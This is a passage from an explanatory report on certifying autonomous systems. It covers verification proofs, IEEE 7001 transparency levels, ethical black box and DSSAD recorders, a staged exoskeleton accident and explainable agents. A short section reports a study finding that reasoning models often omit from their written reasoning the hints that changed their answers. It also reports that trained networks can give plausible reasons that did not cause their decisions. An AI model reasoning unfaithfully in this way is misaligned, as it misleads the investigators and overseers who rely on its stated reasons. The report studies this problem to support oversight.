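An unexpected result can send the system back to an earlier stage. Confirmatory testing is also meant to catch systems that work exactly as designed but whose criteria for success differ from their users'.

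In the delivery-drone example, $p_1$ is the probability that the drone loses its connection and has to land, and $p_2$ is the probability that it regains the connection. The drone must not land on a delivery robot before it completes its delivery:

$$\neg\text{Crash}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{Goal}$$

At first, nobody knows either probability. Assuming they are equal, the model checker Storm calculated that the drone could meet the requirement at least about 93% of the time. If later tests show that the probabilities differ, the developers recalculate with separate values. A regulator might then allow flights only where $p_1$ is no more than 0.15, a limit that suburbs might meet but a city might not.

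If the drone lands only on roofs, it can succeed in the model whatever $p_1$ and $p_2$ are. But it might wait on a roof so long that its battery runs down, so the designer would have to add battery charge to the model.

The calculation makes the proof useful in practice, because a regulator can use it to identify which measurement matters and what value is acceptable. But the figures come from a small grid representing street intersections, and a 7% failure rate would be far too high for a real service if many of the failures were collisions. A regulator would also need legal authority to grant and change such limited approvals, as Bakirtzis and colleagues acknowledge.

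### Assessing the proof and the tool

Before accepting a proof as evidence, a regulator needs people who can judge its theorem, model and assumptions. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and to understand the links with cybersecurity, but it doesn't require knowledge of formal verification. Authorities can delegate assessments to outside technical services, so they could bring in specialists without employing them permanently.

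Regulators might also lack the access they need to check a proof. The EU rules let manufacturers keep their detailed hazard analysis on their own premises, where the authority can inspect it. An inspector could read a theorem during a visit, but the authority would need the files, the tool and possibly hours of computing time to rerun the proof.

Mutual recognition makes a weak assessment more harmful, because one country's mistake can affect many others. ETSC, a road-safety group, makes a similar complaint about the Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised driving system in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*.

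The regulator also needs reason to trust the tool that produced the proof. Aviation has detailed rules for this in DO-330, a companion to DO-178C. For the most critical software, these rules are stricter when a developer uses a verification tool's result to justify skipping other checks, because those checks might have caught a fault that the tool missed.

Qualifying a tool this way takes time, and developers may have to do more work when the tool changes. That is awkward for neural-network verifiers, which are improving quickly. If these verifiers produced independently checkable proofs, as Ladner and colleagues would like, the regulator could concentrate on qualifying the checker.

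Regulators could reduce the work further by publishing some requirements as formulas. Their staff and outside experts would then review each formula once, instead of a different version from every manufacturer. The EU's cut-in threshold is already close to such a formula, although someone would still have to specify the model of the vehicle and its brakes.

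## Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001

A certifier can check a proof only if the developer supplies enough material to do so. Operators, passers-by and accident investigators each need different information about the system. IEEE 7001 sets out what each group should receive, in levels that an assessor can test. The IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, authorised work on the standard in December 2016 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

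*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the drafters' reasoning. It describes a draft of the standard and abbreviates some of the levels, so the published wording may differ in places. The published standard has the same five groups and aim of measurable, testable levels.

### What counts as transparency

Winfield and colleagues cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, more than any other principle. The guidelines did not agree on what it meant. Nobody can test for a property whose definition varies between documents, so IEEE 7001 provides its own. It defines transparency as the transfer of information to a stakeholder (a person or body with an interest in the system) and sets conditions on that information.

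The information a system gives has to be honest, which rules out deception as well as falsehood. A delivery robot that stops because its battery is low would fail this condition if it told the customer that it was waiting for a safe moment to cross, even if the message was reassuring.

The information also has to be relevant to the causes of what the system did. Fisher and colleagues give the example of two speeding cars, one misinformed about the limit and the other avoiding an accident. A log of speed and position would be honest but would not explain why either car was speeding.

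Finally, it has to be meaningful to the person receiving it, in form and level of detail. A list of a care robot's active plans may be what a repair engineer needs, but does not help a patient who wants to know why the robot has come into the room.

The information can come from the designers as well as from the system. A robot can't supply the records of its own testing, for example. According to IEEE, the published standard also covers training data and the engineering process, but not the transparency of one system to another.

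The drafters discussed whether a plain log is enough or should come with an interpretation. Most people can't read a log, but an explanation that the system generates may contain errors. The draft levels include both, with logs for investigators and explanations for users.

### The groups and their levels

The standard serves two non-expert groups, users and the wider public, and three expert groups: safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level above 0 requires a feature or document, and the assessor determines whether it is demonstrably present.

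The drafters could have written levels that most good products would already reach. They did this only for level 1. The higher levels go beyond normal practice, and some depended on techniques that were still the subject of research. For robots, the draft levels for users and investigators were:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
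| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and other actuators |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log that follows an existing open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A "what would you do if ...?" function | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

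Each level for investigators includes everything below it, but the levels for users do not, so a robot could have an interactive guide and no ordinary manual. The published standard has five levels for every group, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* by IEEE SA, the institute's standards arm, so the drafters presumably filled the gap at level 5. IEEE SA says the investigators' scale goes so far because driverless cars had carried simple recorders that showed what went wrong in a crash but not why.

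For the public, level 1 requires that people are unlikely to mistake the system for anything else and that it identifies itself at the start of an interaction. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, because its sensors may record people who never chose to use it.

Lawyers and expert witnesses rely partly on the information given to the other groups, but they may also need to know how carefully the company works. In the drafters' example of a hospital cleaning robot, the company has certified quality management (level 1), an ethical risk assessment (level 2), processes for ethical governance (level 3) and complete audit trails for all of these (level 4).

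### What a certifier can do with the material

The lower levels for certifiers require the developer to provide documents, at a minimum a technical specification and evidence of how it verified and validated the system. The drafters give level 2 to a fictional robot teddy bear that has a toy-safety certificate and available descriptions of the system and its validation. The hospital cleaner must reach level 3, which adds a high-level model or simulation.

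Higher levels may require source code and everything a certifier needs to reproduce the verification and validation, such as test metrics and benchmarks. For a system that learns, this includes the contents and source of the training data. Winfield and colleagues do not say how the draft divided these items between levels 4 and 5.

A formal proof can contribute at any of these levels. A report that a model checker found no violation is ordinary documentation. The checked model itself could count towards level 3 if certifiers can use it to explore how the system behaves. For the highest levels, the developer has to supply enough for someone else to rerun the check.

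Take the mine-inspection robot whose engineers proved that its software orders a return home within two seconds of losing the radio signal. To repeat that proof, a certifier would need:

- the formula, with a definition of every term in it, including what counts as a lost signal;
- the model or code that the engineers checked, and evidence linking it to the software installed on the robot;
- every assumption, including any combinations of sensor readings that the engineers excluded;
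- the tool, with its exact version and settings, and the computing time and memory it needs;
- the expected result, including the number of states explored;
- a few deliberately faulty versions that the tool should reject.

For a theorem prover, the package would also contain the proof script and a list of axioms. For a neural network, it would contain the weights, the mathematically defined set of inputs and the numerical precision.

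A proof is much easier to repeat than a flight test, because no two flights are quite the same, while a model checker run with the same files and settings should give the same result. The certifier can also compare the number of states explored. If it is lower than the engineers reported, something in the package must be different.

A rerun also repeats the engineers' mistakes. If their model leaves out the frozen radio, the certifier's run will too, so the certifier also needs the recorded flights that the engineers compared the model against.

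### Assessing the mine robot

Developers can use the standard in two ways. A System Transparency Assessment records the levels that an existing system reaches. A System Transparency Specification sets the levels that a new system must reach. Winfield and colleagues assess the teddy bear and specify the hospital cleaner:

| Group | Teddy bear (assessed) | Hospital cleaner (required) |
|---|---|---|
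| Users | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Public | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

An earlier risk assessment found that the teddy bear kept no log of events, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate. The toy's transparency score for investigators is based on the assumption that its makers have since added a recorder.

Suppose that the mine robot has an explicit decision program and a neural network, bought from another company, that detects obstacles. An assessment might look like this:

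| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2, 3 | A manual covers lost signals, low batteries and blocked routes. Operators train on an interactive simulation. A button on the control tablet displays the reason for the robot's last action. |
| Public and bystanders | 2 | The robot announces that it is autonomous when it meets someone. Markings show where its cameras are, and the mine publishes what they record and why. |
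| Certifiers | 3 | The supplier provides a specification, verification and validation reports, a simulation, and the files for rerunning the proof about lost signals. It cannot provide the network's training data. |
| Investigators | 2 | The robot records its surroundings and keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands, motor outputs, decisions and reasons. The log uses the supplier's own format. |
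| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | The supplier has certified quality management and an ethical risk assessment, but no process for ethical governance. |

The robot scores only level 2 for investigators because its log isn't in the standard format that level 3 requires. The log already contains the reasons that level 4 requires, but a system can't skip a level on this scale. Adopting a suitable format would therefore raise the robot to level 4. That would have been difficult in 2021, because Winfield and colleagues knew of no logging standard for robots in general.

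One proof can do little for the transparency of the rest of a system. A certifier could rerun the proof about lost signals, but could not reproduce the verification of the network without knowing its training data. The robot needs that network to get home without hitting anything, so a careful assessor would set the certifiers' score at level 3.

To decide whether these levels are high enough, Winfield and colleagues recommend a separate ethical risk assessment under the British standard BS 8611. *RoboTed*, an article about the teddy bear on the robotics website Robohub, quotes the standard's definition of ethical harm, which covers damage to psychological, societal and environmental well-being. For the mine robot, the ordinary safety analysis matters at least as much. If the robot could cause an explosion, investigators would need to know why it flew where it did, which is a good reason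 to require level 4.

The developer should also justify the levels it leaves out. The hospital cleaner's specification omits levels 4 and 5 for investigators because the machine has only a few behaviours and does not learn. If a later model learned, the company would have to reconsider that omission.

### Weaknesses and the drafters' replies

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so almost any robot with a decent manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues reply that describing a system only as "compliant" would be misleading, and that the correct description gives its level for each group. This helps a regulator, who can insist on seeing the whole assessment, more than a shopper who sees only the word "compliant" on a box.

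A second weakness is that the standard doesn't specify which level of transparency a particular use requires. The drafters were writing for systems as different as care robots and loan software, so they left this to risk assessment. They hoped that more specific standards would follow, for instance on vehicles or healthcare, and named these as one sign of success. According to IEEE, the working group had no further projects under way by December 2025.

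The drafters also included some higher levels that no ready technique could meet at the time, including the "why" and "what if" functions for users and the more demanding kinds of verification for systems that learn. They wanted to challenge designers, and they argue that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes a gap.

Researchers have since worked on both functions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) had people rate explanations from agents with explicit beliefs and goals, including whether they were satisfying and detailed enough. "What if" questions seem harder. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026), a research review with its own scale from 0 to 5, reserves the top level for systems that can explain all their behaviour, including what they would do hypothetically. The most ambitious work it covers is well below that level.

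An explicit decision program makes it easier to answer questions such as "what would you do if you lost the signal now?" Software can give the program that situation and report which plan it selects, much as a model checker does for every situation in turn. The answer would cover the robot's choice, but not whether its obstacle detector would work on the way home.

Even a yes-or-no test can involve judgement. Assessors can easily confirm that a manual exists, but they might disagree about whether it is meaningful to a frightened patient. A high level also shows only that information is available, not that it is reassuring. The teddy bear's risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to it or believe that it cared for them. A certificate of electrical toy safety covers neither hazard, yet it is part of the evidence for level 2.

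### Security and privacy

Transparency can make a system easier to attack. For example, anyone who knows that the mine robot flies home when it loses its signal could stop the inspection with a radio jammer. Winfield and colleagues accept that secrecy is often a first line of defence and recommend tying transparency assessments closely to information-security standards such as ISO 27001. They still want developers to disclose how they protect sensitive information. This is often safe because good encryption stays secure even when attackers know the method.

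Separate scales for each group also help, because a high level for certifiers does not oblige a supplier to publish anything. The mine robot's supplier could give certifiers its source code under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public only what the cameras record.

Privacy is harder to protect this way, because an investigator may need the sensitive information itself. An explanation from the teddy bear might reveal something personal about its owner. The hospital cleaner's specification requires level 3 for investigators but also rules out recording personal data. Level 3 includes the level 1 requirement to record the robot's surroundings, which in a hospital include patients. The company could use sensors that measure distances without identifying anyone, but investigators might then lose details that a camera would have captured.

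*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends that future standards require recorders that keep sensor data and, if possible, the system's reasoning from the minutes before an incident. Keeping only those minutes would limit the intrusion on privacy, but the paper leaves the conflict between accountability and privacy for future discussions. Winfield and colleagues also leave the balance to risk assessment, so each developer decides alone unless a regulator steps in.

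### Adoption since 2022

The standard was still active at the end of 2025 and is free. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists it, and *IEEE P7001*, the drafters' paper, had 95 citations on the University of Bath's research portal by mid-2026. Both are evidence of interest among researchers and policymakers. Published assessments of real products are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether different assessors would give a system the same levels or whether developers change their designs because of the results.

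IEEE also publishes other ways to assess transparency besides IEEE 7001. A certification specification from IEEE (2022) has separate transparency criteria with up to three levels. Another IEEE method gives an AI system seven scores for trustworthiness, one of them for transparency. A buyer told only that a robot "meets IEEE transparency criteria" would therefore not know which criteria were used.

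### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make each system transparent enough for its deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is an organisation or person using the system professionally, such as the company that runs the mine.

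The provider must also supply clear instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, human oversight arrangements and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret its logs. This resembles level 1 for users, but Article 13 is more specific about the contents and does not require a "why" button for requesting explanations.

Article 13 serves a narrower audience than the standard because it is addressed to deployers. If a care home runs a robot, the deployer is the home, not the resident. Other parts of the Act cover some of the remaining groups, for example by requiring technical documentation for authorities and notice to people who are interacting with an AI system. Article 13 also requires "sufficient" transparency but, unlike IEEE 7001, has no scale for measuring it. The standard does not determine which level on its scale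 is sufficient.

The duty does not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both dates. The rules will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

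Many autonomous machines will never come under Article 13 directly. The Act lists product laws in two sections, and only a few of its articles apply to products in Section B. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that Article 13 is not among them. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Omnibus moved machinery there too, which would normally include an inspection robot that drives on the ground.

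Machinery makers will probably face a similar duty under machinery safety rules. The European Commission must add the Act's high-risk requirements to those rules for machinery whose AI counts as high-risk. The changes must apply from 2 August 2028, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly briefing, and will also have direct effect in Northern Ireland.

Meeting IEEE 7001 will not create a legal presumption that a system satisfies Article 13, because only harmonised standards, which the EU has formally recognised for the purpose, can do that. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for AI systems had appeared, on quality management. European standards bodies have also adopted a vocabulary for describing AI transparency, CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), but it was not yet a harmonised standard.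 For now, a developer could use an IEEE 7001 assessment to find missing information, but must still check the system's instructions against the law line by line.

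## Recording and explaining what a system did

IEEE 7001 calls for logs that accident investigators can use and explanations that ordinary users can understand. A log records what a system sensed, decided and did, while an explanation identifies the causes of a particular action. Both can be wrong, and their reliability depends on what the recorder keeps and whether the explanation comes from the same process that made the decision.

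### The ethical black box

Large aircraft began carrying flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones record more than a thousand quantities. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record sensor readings and the system's internal state so that investigators could find out how and why a robot had caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea and argued that every driverless car should have to carry the same standard recorder.

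*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turns the proposal into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. The recorder collects data from the robot's sensors, decision-making software and motors. For each motor, it can record both the position the software ordered and the position the motor reached, so an investigator can distinguish a bad command from a motor that failed to carry out a good one. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

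One example in the draft is a record from a small wheeled robot that is turning left to avoid something on its right. It includes:

| Item | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Date and time | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20 |
| Wheel angles | −175.54 and 102.09 |
| Infrared sensors | 0.23 on sensor 6, 0.15 on sensor 7, 0.05 on the other six |
| Decision | Code 0020 |
| Reason | "obstacle detected" |

Because the record has both the reason and the readings, an investigator can compare them. Two neighbouring sensors gave higher readings than the rest, which fits an obstacle on one side. If all eight had read 0.05, the investigator would have grounds to doubt the stated reason.

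However, the draft doesn't guarantee such a useful record. It requires only labels, times and a checksum (a short code calculated from the contents) in each record of the robot's operation. Sensor readings, motor positions and decisions are optional, and the reason for a decision can be blank. Manufacturers also choose what their decision codes mean, so an investigator needs the manufacturer's list to read them. The simple type of checksum used reveals accidental damage but not tampering, because anyone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum.

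The draft suggests recording movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A robot moving at 1 m/s travels two metres between records, far enough to bump into someone without the records clearly showing it. A car at 50 km/h would travel 28 metres in that time, so vehicles need much more frequent records.

### What automated vehicles have to record

Conventional cars already have event data recorders, but these typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist may therefore leave no record, as Chen and Hynd (2025) explain in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of technical advice to the British government.

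The UN rules of June 2026 on automated driving require a different recorder, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). The version of the rules for countries that approve vehicles before sale is UN Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). An earlier regulation, No. 157, already had DSSAD requirements for automated lane keeping.

A DSSAD keeps two kinds of data. The first is a timestamped list of events. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, it records when automated driving is switched on or off, when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain, and when the system falls back to a safer state. Chen and Hynd add detected collisions, serious faults and requests for a person to take over. The second kind is a detailed record of the vehicle's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026),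 the working group on recorders agreed in April 2026 that this record should include images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after the trigger.

For the robotaxi that struck a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with the person trapped underneath, the collision would have triggered the detailed recording. The images might have shown where the pedestrian went, but they would have ended too soon if the car had waited more than seven seconds before pulling over, unless the second manoeuvre counted as a new trigger. Images also couldn't show whether the software had registered a person under the car. The recorder would have to keep the software's list of the objects around the car to show that.

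The events in these lists do not include the reasons for the system's decisions. A DSSAD can show that the automated system was driving and that it braked late, but it does not have to show why. IEEE 7001 requires that explanation at level 4 for investigators.

A DSSAD is meant partly to settle who was in control. Chen and Hynd explain that if the automated system was driving, the record can establish that the manufacturer, or in Britain the company authorised to answer for the vehicle, is legally liable instead of the person on board. Air accident investigators, by contrast, collect information only to improve safety, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). Others may not use it to punish individuals or pursue legal claims, which encourages people to speak openly.

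Manufacturers have a reason to keep as few records as the rules allow, because those records can make them liable. Investigators may also need the manufacturer's help to read the data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note on a draft of the global rules, explains that the data must be in a standard format and protected against tampering, but that the manufacturer supplies the information for interpreting it. The note adds that the rules do not automatically change American law.

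*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts makers, warns that keeping non-essential data would inflate storage costs. Recording in detail only around trigger events limits the cost, but somebody has to decide in advance which events will matter. A trigger based on collisions, for example, would miss a robotaxi that stops gently and blocks a fire engine.

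### A staged accident

Robot accidents are hard to study because developers rarely publish the logs. Winfield and others at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory have therefore staged accidents and had people investigate them. One advantage is that the organisers know what happened, at least for the parts they planned.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes the investigation of a simulated accident involving a powered frame that helps its wearer lift things. The frame takes its commands from the wearer's muscles, so it is barely autonomous, but its log raised problems that would apply to any robot. The recorder was meant to save twelve values once a second: muscle signals and the resulting commands for each arm, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

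In February 2024, volunteers acted out the story in a room set up as a warehouse. Paul, who was wearing the exoskeleton, argued with his supervisor, Mike. They scuffled, and Mike fell and hurt his back. Mike said Paul had used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denied. Paul then went back to work alone, against his manager's advice. A box fell on his face, and he later said the exoskeleton had stopped responding and kept him from protecting himself. The manager suspected Paul had been too upset to control it properly.

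Two investigators, who had not seen any of this, inspected the scene, interviewed the participants and then examined the log. They reached different levels of confidence about the two accidents:

| Question | What the log showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | No movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but the muscle signals were missing | Perhaps not, with low confidence |
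| Why did the box fall? | Every value dropped to zero at the time of the accident | The exoskeleton lost power, with high confidence |

The muscle signals were missing because of an unplanned fault on the day. Even with them, the log might not have settled the question. A shove can take less than a second, and the elbows were the only joints recorded, so a push from the shoulder might have left little trace.

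The conclusion about the power loss was correct, since the organisers had cut the power on purpose, but the log was weaker evidence for it than it seemed. The investigators pointed out afterwards that a record full of zeros could also mean the recorder had failed, and this recorder had already failed to save the muscle signals that day. Other evidence pointed to the exoskeleton rather than the recorder. Paul said it had stopped responding, and the paramedic could not move his arm because the frame had gone stiff.

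Winfield and colleagues recommend adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry showing that the robot is switched on and working. Zeros alongside a heartbeat would suggest faulty readings, while a missing heartbeat would suggest that the robot had stopped working. But this recorder received its data over Bluetooth, so a broken connection could also have stopped the heartbeat. A recorder with its own power supply could note when the connection dropped.

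The log did not record that Paul had ignored his manager's advice or that no supervisor was present. The investigators learned this from the interviews, and recommended requiring workers to obey an instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor. They also recommended that colleagues keep a minimum distance from the wearer, to help prevent another fall like Mike's. Their two technical recommendations were that the exoskeleton should not freeze under load when it loses power, and that an alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

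The investigators also thought they should have read the log before interviewing witnesses, so that they could ask better questions, but they saw a risk in this because a log is persuasive but incomplete. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, treat a robot's data as another form of witness testimony, to compare with what people remember. The investigators found the exoskeleton's data hard to interpret, and wanted both software to plot or replay the log and an expert on the machine. IEEE 7001 reserves such visualisation software for its highest level.

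### Tracing an action back to its causes

A log can contain everything needed to explain an action but take too long to understand when someone has only ten seconds. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a design that answers questions automatically. It combines a BDI agent, which chooses plans from explicit beliefs and goals, with a program called the Explainer. All of the robot's information passes through these two components, except that other parts may communicate directly to avoid delays, but they must send the Explainer a copy.

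One example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. It visits a series of waypoints, takes a radiation reading at each, keeps a set distance from the steel drums, and avoids areas of high radiation if it can. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. The operator asks why it went to C rather than B.

The Explainer can work backwards through what it has stored:

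1. The rover drove to C because the agent had selected a plan to go there.
2. The agent selected that plan because it had abandoned the plan to go to B.
3. It abandoned the plan to go to B because it believed there was an obstacle on the way, and a rule forbids collisions.
4. It held that belief because of a particular sensor reading.

The operator needs to be told only the third and fourth steps: the sensors indicated an obstacle between A and B, and the rover is not supposed to hit obstacles. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing a picture of the obstacle, which is valuable because the operator can then see whether the agent's belief was true. If the picture shows a shadow on the floor, the agent made a reasonable choice based on false information, and engineers should check the obstacle detector.

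The right explanation depends on what the operator asks. "Why C instead of B?" can be answered by pointing to the obstacle that ruled out B. If the operator asks "why C instead of D?", the explanation has to say why the agent preferred C when both waypoints were free. In an emergency, a shorter answer may be safer than a complete one.

The draft standard for the ethical black box also mentions why-questions as a use for the recorder, but a robot that consulted its own recorder would break the rule that data flows only from the robot to the recorder. The Explainer avoids this conflict by keeping its own store. A robot could have a sealed recorder for investigators and an Explainer for the operator.

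### Testing a safety rule by asking

The same design can answer questions about things the rover has not done. For example, a nuclear inspector who wants to check that the rover will not choose to go too close to a drum can pick a waypoint X inside the forbidden distance and ask, "why can't you go to Waypoint X?"

As a dry run, the Explainer instructs the agent to go to X. The agent looks for a plan it could use, but the plan's conditions are not met because the agent's map puts X too close to a drum. The Explainer turns the failed condition into an answer. If the agent had accepted the instruction, the inspector would have found a fault without sending the rover near a drum. Developers could run the same test in a simulation before connecting the agent to a robot.

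An ordinary BDI agent has to be modified so that the Explainer can trigger its reasoning on request and identify what blocked the plan. The dry run also has to leave the agent's state unchanged, since a leftover goal of going to X would be worse than no test. Luckcuck and colleagues had not implemented the architecture when they wrote the paper in October 2022, so the rover's answers only illustrate what the architecture should produce.

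A rover that refused every instruction would pass any number of tests like this one, so an inspector should also ask about waypoints just outside the limit. Each dry run covers only one instruction and one set of beliefs. The rover might correctly refuse to go to X on an ordinary day but accept when its battery is low or when the only other route has high radiation. Ruling that out requires checking every combination of instruction and beliefs, which a model checker can do.

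There is little evidence on which explanations people find most useful. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two studies in which researchers built a system and then tested its explanations on users, one with 30 participants and the other with 38. Participants in both often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action, although for some actions it helped to mention the conditions that made the action possible. In the larger study, the researchers suggested that people might have preferred the goal-based explanations only because they were longer and more detailed. In a third study, 16 people with a stake in nuclear robotics read about scenarios and said what they would want to know.

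These samples are small. If 60% of 30 participants prefer one kind of explanation, the share in the wider population could plausibly be from about 42% to 75%. Preference is also a weak test, because people may like an explanation that is wrong. A better experiment would measure whether the explanation helps participants predict what the robot does next.

### When the explanation has a separate source

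The rover's explanation is trustworthy because it consists of the conditions that the agent checked. Even an explicit program can record the wrong reason, however. If a programmer hard-codes "obstacle detected" as the logged reason for turning left and a colleague later changes the condition for the turn, the log will still show the old reason. The software should therefore generate the reason from the condition itself.

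A neural network that steers from camera images has no such conditions to record. Engineers can use another program to estimate afterwards which parts of the image affected the output most, or they can train the network to produce a written reason along with its steering. A written reason is easier to understand than the rover's trace, but it may have played no part in the decision. Training rewards the network for text that looks like a good explanation, so it can write "slowing for the pedestrian" when a pedestrian is in view, even if the car slowed because the vehicle ahead did.

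Investigators can test an explanation of a system's behaviour by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) did this for driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path. Removing information about the car's own motion and its route made the plans much worse, but removing the written reasoning made little difference, which suggests that the reasoning had little effect on the path.

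An investigator can't assume that the reasoning a language model writes before it answers lists everything that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and answering exam questions is simpler than working as an agent, so these percentages may not apply to current agents.

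A good record can partly make up for this. If the recorder has kept the network's exact inputs and version, engineers can rerun the network with the pedestrian removed from the image and see whether it still brakes. This requires recording far more data than an image every ten seconds. Each test also identifies a cause for only one decision and doesn't provide a general rule for predicting the next.

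The rover has a similar limit. Its explanation goes only as far as "the sensors indicated an obstacle", and if a neural network interprets the sensor data, the trace can't show why the network detected one. An explicit decision program lets engineers identify which part of the system is unexplained, but it doesn't explain that part.

### One plan, three kinds of evidence

The record, the explanation and the proof answer different questions about the rover:

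| Evidence | Question | What it covers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | What happened? | One period of operation | Missing readings, a wrong clock, a failed recorder |
| Explanation | Why did the agent choose this? | One decision | A false belief, or a reason that was not the real cause |
| Proof | Could the agent ever choose otherwise? | Every case within the assumptions | A wrong formula, or an assumption that does not hold |

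With an explicit decision program, all three can come from the same few lines of code. Suppose the rover has a plan for driving to a waypoint, with the condition that the agent believes the waypoint is far enough from every drum. The recorder saves the time, the name of the plan and the beliefs that satisfied the condition. The Explainer puts the condition into words. A model checker such as AJPF tries every combination of beliefs the agent could have, and checks that

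$$\Box(B\,\text{tooClose}(X) \Rightarrow \neg I\,\text{goTo}(X))$$

In words, whenever the agent believes that X is too close to a drum, it does not intend to go there.

Suppose workers find the rover touching a drum. The log shows that it drove to X and that the agent then believed X was a safe distance from the drum. The Explainer traces this belief to the map. The proof covers how the agent acts on its beliefs, and the agent acted consistently with the proof, so the engineers can leave the decision program alone and check the map. Someone may have moved the drum after the last survey.

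The log could instead show that the agent believed X was too close and went there anyway. The proof rules this out, so either the recorder is wrong or the proof does not apply to this rover. The engineers would first check whether the software on the rover was the version they had verified.

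## Public disclosure and public trust

Engineers can compare a rover's log with its proof, but most people who share a road with a driverless car will never see the car's log or proof. They still have to decide whether to get into the car or step off the kerb in front of it. Ideally their trust would be calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with the system's actual reliability.

### Too much trust and too little

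In *Trust in Automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Too much trust leads people to use a machine for jobs it can't do, and too little leads them to refuse one that would serve them better than the alternative. A survey showing that trust has risen is therefore good news only if people had trusted the machine less than they should have.

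Lee and See also distinguish trust in a whole system from trust in one of its functions. A passenger might reasonably trust a robotaxi on a dry city street but refuse to ride in it through a flood.

People don't always trust a machine less after watching it perform badly. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot, although half had watched it navigate poorly minutes earlier.

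Personal experience is a poor guide to rare dangers. Suppose someone takes twenty robotaxi trips of five miles each. At the crash rate the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found for human drivers, 4.06 per million miles, the chance of a crash in those 100 miles is about 0.04%. At Waymo's rate of 1.28, it is about 0.01%. At either rate, the passenger will almost certainly complete all twenty trips without a crash.

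### Relying on someone who can read the proof

Most people cannot make much direct use of either experience or a proof, so they rely on a regulator that can examine the evidence. How much an approval should raise their confidence depends on how often the regulator makes mistakes.

Suppose that half of the systems submitted to a regulator are acceptable, and that it approves 95% of those. If it also approves 10% of the unacceptable ones, the chance that an approved system is acceptable is

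$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.10} \approx 90\%$$

If pressure from applicants leads it to approve 50% of the unacceptable ones, the figure falls to about 66%, although the certificate looks the same in both cases.

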